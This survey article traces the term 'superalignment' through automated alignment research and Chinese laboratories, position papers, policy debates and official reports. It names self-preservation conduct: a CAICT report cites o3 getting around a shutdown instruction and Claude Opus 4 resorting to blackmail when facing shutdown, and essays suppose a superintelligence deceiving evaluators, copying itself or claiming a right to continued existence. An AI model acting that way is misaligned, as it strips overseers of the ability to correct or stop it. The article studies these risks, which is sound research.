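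The August study also relied on measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of agents ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery, and had them search for training methods that reduced each fault without making the model less capable. The best methods worked on all ten. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any, though the agents could refine their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues cited Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement for the possibility that AI companies would hand such research over to AI, and called the work "automating alignment research".

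They chose these faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them. They warned that an automated researcher could be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, because the people checking its work might miss its mistakes.

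## 超级对齐 in Chinese laboratories, institutes and policy debate

The researchers at Huawei, Alibaba and Renmin University who took up OpenAI's experiment wrote in English. In Chinese, the usual word for superalignment is 超级对齐 (chaoji duiqi), a literal translation in which 超级 means "super" and 对齐 means "to line up". The word for superintelligence, 超级智能, begins with the same 超级.

Chinese writers already had the term 价值对齐 (jiazhi duiqi), "value alignment", for making AI conform to human values. That term doesn't indicate how capable the AI is. 超级对齐 does, but it leaves out what the AI should be aligned with, so writers who borrow it have to decide. OpenAI chose human intent, but Chinese authors have often returned to values.

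### Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University computer scientist who founded Zhipu AI, included superalignment among the next steps for the company's GLM language models in two sets of slides from 2024. One slide in the English set, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, pairs "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" and puts "AI Security" next to the second term. The other items on the slide are a model built from the start to handle images as well as text and an operating system built around a language model.

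Tang's Chinese slides, *GLM*, are more specific. He lists researching 超级对齐 and solving the safety problems of superintelligence as one task, and asks how to achieve a superalignment "that conforms to human values". Another slide includes a 2023 forecast that AI would surpass people in every area within 5 to 20 years by teaching itself. Tang was planning to build superintelligence and treated superalignment as part of that work, but his slides include no method for achieving superalignment.

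In December 2024 he and four colleagues, led by Huang Minlie of Tsinghua, proposed one in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*. They credited OpenAI with the term in a footnote, but wanted to pin down its meaning. They began with what ordinary training takes for granted. A company that fine-tunes a model on example answers treats every example as correct. RLHF then looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

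E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_sft)

Here r(x, y) is the score a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the model in training, P_θ, has drifted from the fine-tuned model it started as, P_sft, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Both steps assume that people's examples and preferences contain no mistakes, an assumption that fails once experts can't judge the answers reliably.

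Huang, Tang and their colleagues defined superalignment as designing algorithms that learn scalably from "noisy-labeled" data when a task is very complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than they are. They believed that AI was already superhuman at many tasks, and cited competition-level programming as work that exceeds people's ability to supervise it. Their definition can therefore apply to existing language models, whereas OpenAI had set out to align systems much smarter than people.

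The definition also makes the problem look more like ordinary machine learning, which has many techniques for handling bad labels. Those techniques work best when the errors are roughly random. A model that deceives its supervisors would cause errors that all favour the model, and more labels would not cancel them out. Huang, Tang and their colleagues mentioned deliberate deception only as a topic for future research.

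They proposed a training loop with three models:

1. An attacker writes questions that the learner is likely to get wrong.
2. The learner, which is the model to be aligned, answers them.
3. A critic explains in writing what is good or bad about each answer.
4. The learner trains on the critiques, and the loop starts again.

Human experts check only a small proportion of cases. All three models can be versions of the same one, which keeps computing costs low, but the critic may then miss the same errors as the learner. The group called the framework conceptual and expected it to work first in mathematics and programming. They cited AutoDetect as a partial precedent for the attacker. In that system, one AI agent lists skills, a second writes questions and a third looks for patterns in the bad answers. AutoDetect found weaknesses in models such as ChatGPT and Claude with a success rate above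 30%.

The group also reviewed evidence against such loops. Models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to produce less varied answers, and in one study fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it. Another study found that self-improvement depends on a model being better at judging answers than at writing them. OpenAI's plan also depended on judging being easier than writing, but people would do the judging with help from AI.

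In July 2026 Tang told Zhipu's employees in an internal letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial results. The news site TechNode, summarising a Chinese report, listed "extreme safety governance" as one of his four technical priorities, together with long tasks, autonomous agents and "fully self-training". Tang also singled out interpretability as a major direction for safety research. The English summary does not mention superalignment, but the Chinese letter might still use 超级对齐.

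Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab were still using the English word in their slides for ICML 2026. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted training methods on a chart of capability against safety and labelled scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods "Superalignment".

### The Beijing laboratory and super co-alignment

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the laboratory has more than 50 researchers, in fields from AI and brain science to psychology and ethics. Its founding director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, according to *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

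The laboratory made its first official appearance on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. At the forum, the city announced a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix" for AI safety and governance, which groups seven of its key laboratories. Beijing Normal University announced that Liu Chao, one of its psychology professors, would be the laboratory's deputy director. The university's announcement does not name the body that designated the laboratory or give a date.

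It was very probably the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, which issues the application form for the city's key laboratories, *北京市重点实验室申报书* (2024). The form requires applicants to base a laboratory's name on the research fields in that year's official guide and to choose a name that will stay relevant over the medium to long term. If this laboratory applied in the 2024 round, the commission either listed superalignment as a field or accepted it as a good enough fit.

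The laboratory's remit covers oversight and risk control of frontier models and superintelligence, including trials on frontier models. It aims to develop a "Beijing Approach" and to guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". One of its research goals is a form of superalignment that combines external supervision with "internal mechanism alignment", the approach Zeng's group set out in an April 2025 position paper.

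*Redefining Superalignment* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version, apparently the first, of *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. It proposed redefining OpenAI's word as "human-AI co-alignment towards a sustainable symbiotic society". In the later version, the researchers coined their own term for their approach, "super co-alignment". They thanked a Beijing municipal science project for funding.

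Zhao and colleagues took up OpenAI's question but doubted that its methods would be enough. They thought a superintelligence might deceive weaker evaluators, and that even honest supervision is limited because a system trained on people's signals can be no better aligned than those signals. They wanted two kinds of alignment to work together.

In external oversight, automated tools look for cases where an AI's behaviour departs from human values, trace the cause and correct it. The tools have to be interpretable, and people make the final decisions. Human values change over time and differ between cultures, so the safeguards have to adapt.

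"Intrinsic proactive alignment" is meant to make an AI care about people without being told to. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from an account of how morality evolved, in which mammals' care for their young gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. They wanted an AI to develop in a similar order. It would first learn to perceive itself and the effects of its actions, then to tell itself apart from others and infer what they think and feel, and finally to treat their interests as its own. They compared this to teaching a child and argued that the teaching has to start now, while people can still control AI.

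Zhao and colleagues still wanted external supervision to set "inviolable red lines", such as protecting human safety. But they saw no reason why a superintelligence would accept fixed human values for ever, and thought it might demand rights of its own, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. They therefore argued that people would have to change as well and work out shared values with it. Under the group's first list of principles, humans should respect AI's privacy, AI should be altruistic and safe, and both should trust each other. Zhao and colleagues admitted that none of this would guarantee harmony, and that a failure on either side would ruin the arrangement.

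Empathy may not help as much as they hoped. They acknowledged that a system that understands people's minds well is also better placed to manipulate them, which is why they kept external oversight. But someone still has to find out whether the AI cares or only behaves as if it does, which is the problem OpenAI's validation tests were supposed to solve. The experiments they cited, in which simple agents put others' interests before their own, do not answer that question. It is also unclear who would prevail if a superintelligence with a say in setting the shared values objected to one of the red lines. OpenAI's version avoided this conflict by giving AI no say in setting the values.

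### Policy and philosophy

Some Chinese writers have used "superalignment" to name one side in a debate over AI development. Chen and Wu (2024), of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, described "effective acceleration" and "superalignment" as the industry's two mainstream outlooks in their journal article *人工智能"有效加速"与"超级对齐"发展观辨析*. "Effective acceleration" presumably refers to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Chen and Wu argued that disagreement between the two camps was holding back good decisions on both development and governance, and proposed combining "alignment, acceleration and co-governance".

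Chen and Wu's two camps are compatible, and OpenAI, which coined the term "superalignment", largely supported both. It never presented superalignment as a reason to slow down, and Sutskever's next company promised speed as well as safety. The contrast Chen and Wu draw is still understandable after the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023.

Yang Qingfeng, a scholar at Fudan University, treated superalignment as a technique and compared it with the alternatives. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, published that September, discussed four scientific responses to the danger:

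- "Scientist AI", usually associated with Yoshua Bengio, would explain the world without acting in it. Yang noted that many consider it too idealistic.
- Superalignment has a sound logical basis, in his view, because many scientists consider value alignment the best way to manage the risks of less advanced AI. But it faces the paradox of "the weak defeating the strong".
- Feeding models synthetic data until their performance collapses would delay superintelligence. This is controversial.
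- Data distillation could be used to weaken a superintelligence.

He preferred a principle of treating humans as ends, a phrase that recalls Kant. Under this principle, a superintelligence ordered to shut down would obey because people are its highest purpose. It would not try to talk them out of the order or copy itself to survive.

The paradox is less of an obstacle if supervision doesn't have to be a contest. It wasn't one in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, though none of the student models there was trying to deceive its teacher. Yang's alternative faces the paradox too, because getting a superintelligence to adopt his principle, and checking that it had, would itself be superalignment. A machine might also conclude that it could serve people best by staying switched on.

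Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, began an article with the end of OpenAI's superalignment team and went on to attack the older term, declaring that "value alignment is a pseudo-concept". The article dates from 2026, since it cites a paper from that February. Zilan Qian published an AI-assisted English translation.

Wang made three main objections. First, values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, so there is no fixed target to align with. Second, "humanity" has no spokesperson, and a few American companies are writing everyone's values for them. Third, chatbots also change their users, who come to write and judge more like them. He concluded that much alignment work is theatre that calms the public. He wanted open deliberation instead, with companies disclosing who drafted an AI's values, how they settle conflicts between those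 values, and how much money and compute they spend on alignment.

Wang's third objection resembles the case for co-alignment, although Zeng's group was planning for superintelligence and Wang wanted to drop the word from public debate. Qian agreed with Wang that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way, but she considered alignment researchers' work real and important and thought he was too hard on them. She also doubted that governments could wait for dangers to appear before making policy. Wang cited striking statistics for parts of his case but named only the institutions behind them, not the papers, so his argument is better judged without those figures.

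The closure of OpenAI's team is weak evidence for Wang's conclusion. Leike had left the choice of values to others, and the team was short of compute, according to Fortune's sources. A company's failure to support research may not mean that the problem is unsolvable. Even if every group had its say and agreed on what AI should do, engineers would still need research on how to make a very capable system do it. Wang's demand for published compute figures is easier to defend, because they would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its 20% compute promise.

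### The wording of official documents

The key laboratory belongs to a programme run by the city of Beijing, not the national government. Zeng also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which a municipal bureau supervises, according to Beijing Normal University. The laboratory's name shows that city officials were willing to endorse the word "superalignment", but national bodies seem to prefer other terms.

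In September 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised a year later. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarised several commentaries on the first edition, including one in which a researcher at a government cybersecurity centre highlighted the Framework's provisions on value alignment, loss of human control and emergency response. In January 2025 TC260 followed the Framework with a draft map of 24 existing and future standards, including planned standards on "safety alignment" and loss of control. In March a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set out plans for its own standards, which touch on interpretability and the safety of AI agents.

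In the same issue, Concordia AI used "superalignment" for research, such as Alibaba's paper on debate, but not in its summaries of the official plans. The word's absence from those summaries is only indirect evidence about the Chinese originals, and is not evidence about the wording of the Framework's 2025 revision.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, discussed many of the same dangers in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance for 2025. The report warned of failures of value alignment (价值对齐) and loss of control over models. Its examples included OpenAI's o3, which got around a shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 tests, and Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. The report also noted that work on artificial superintelligence was moving from theory to early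 practice.

As a remedy, CAICT proposed 安全对齐 ("safety alignment"), meaning training today's models to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. It recommended choosing training data carefully and fine-tuning on small sets of safety questions. It also used 可扩展监督 ("scalable oversight") for monitoring a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The term 超级对齐 does not appear in the chapters on technical risks and model development, where it would fit most naturally. Only a handful of texts were checked, so the term could appear elsewhere in CAICT's publications or in other official documents.
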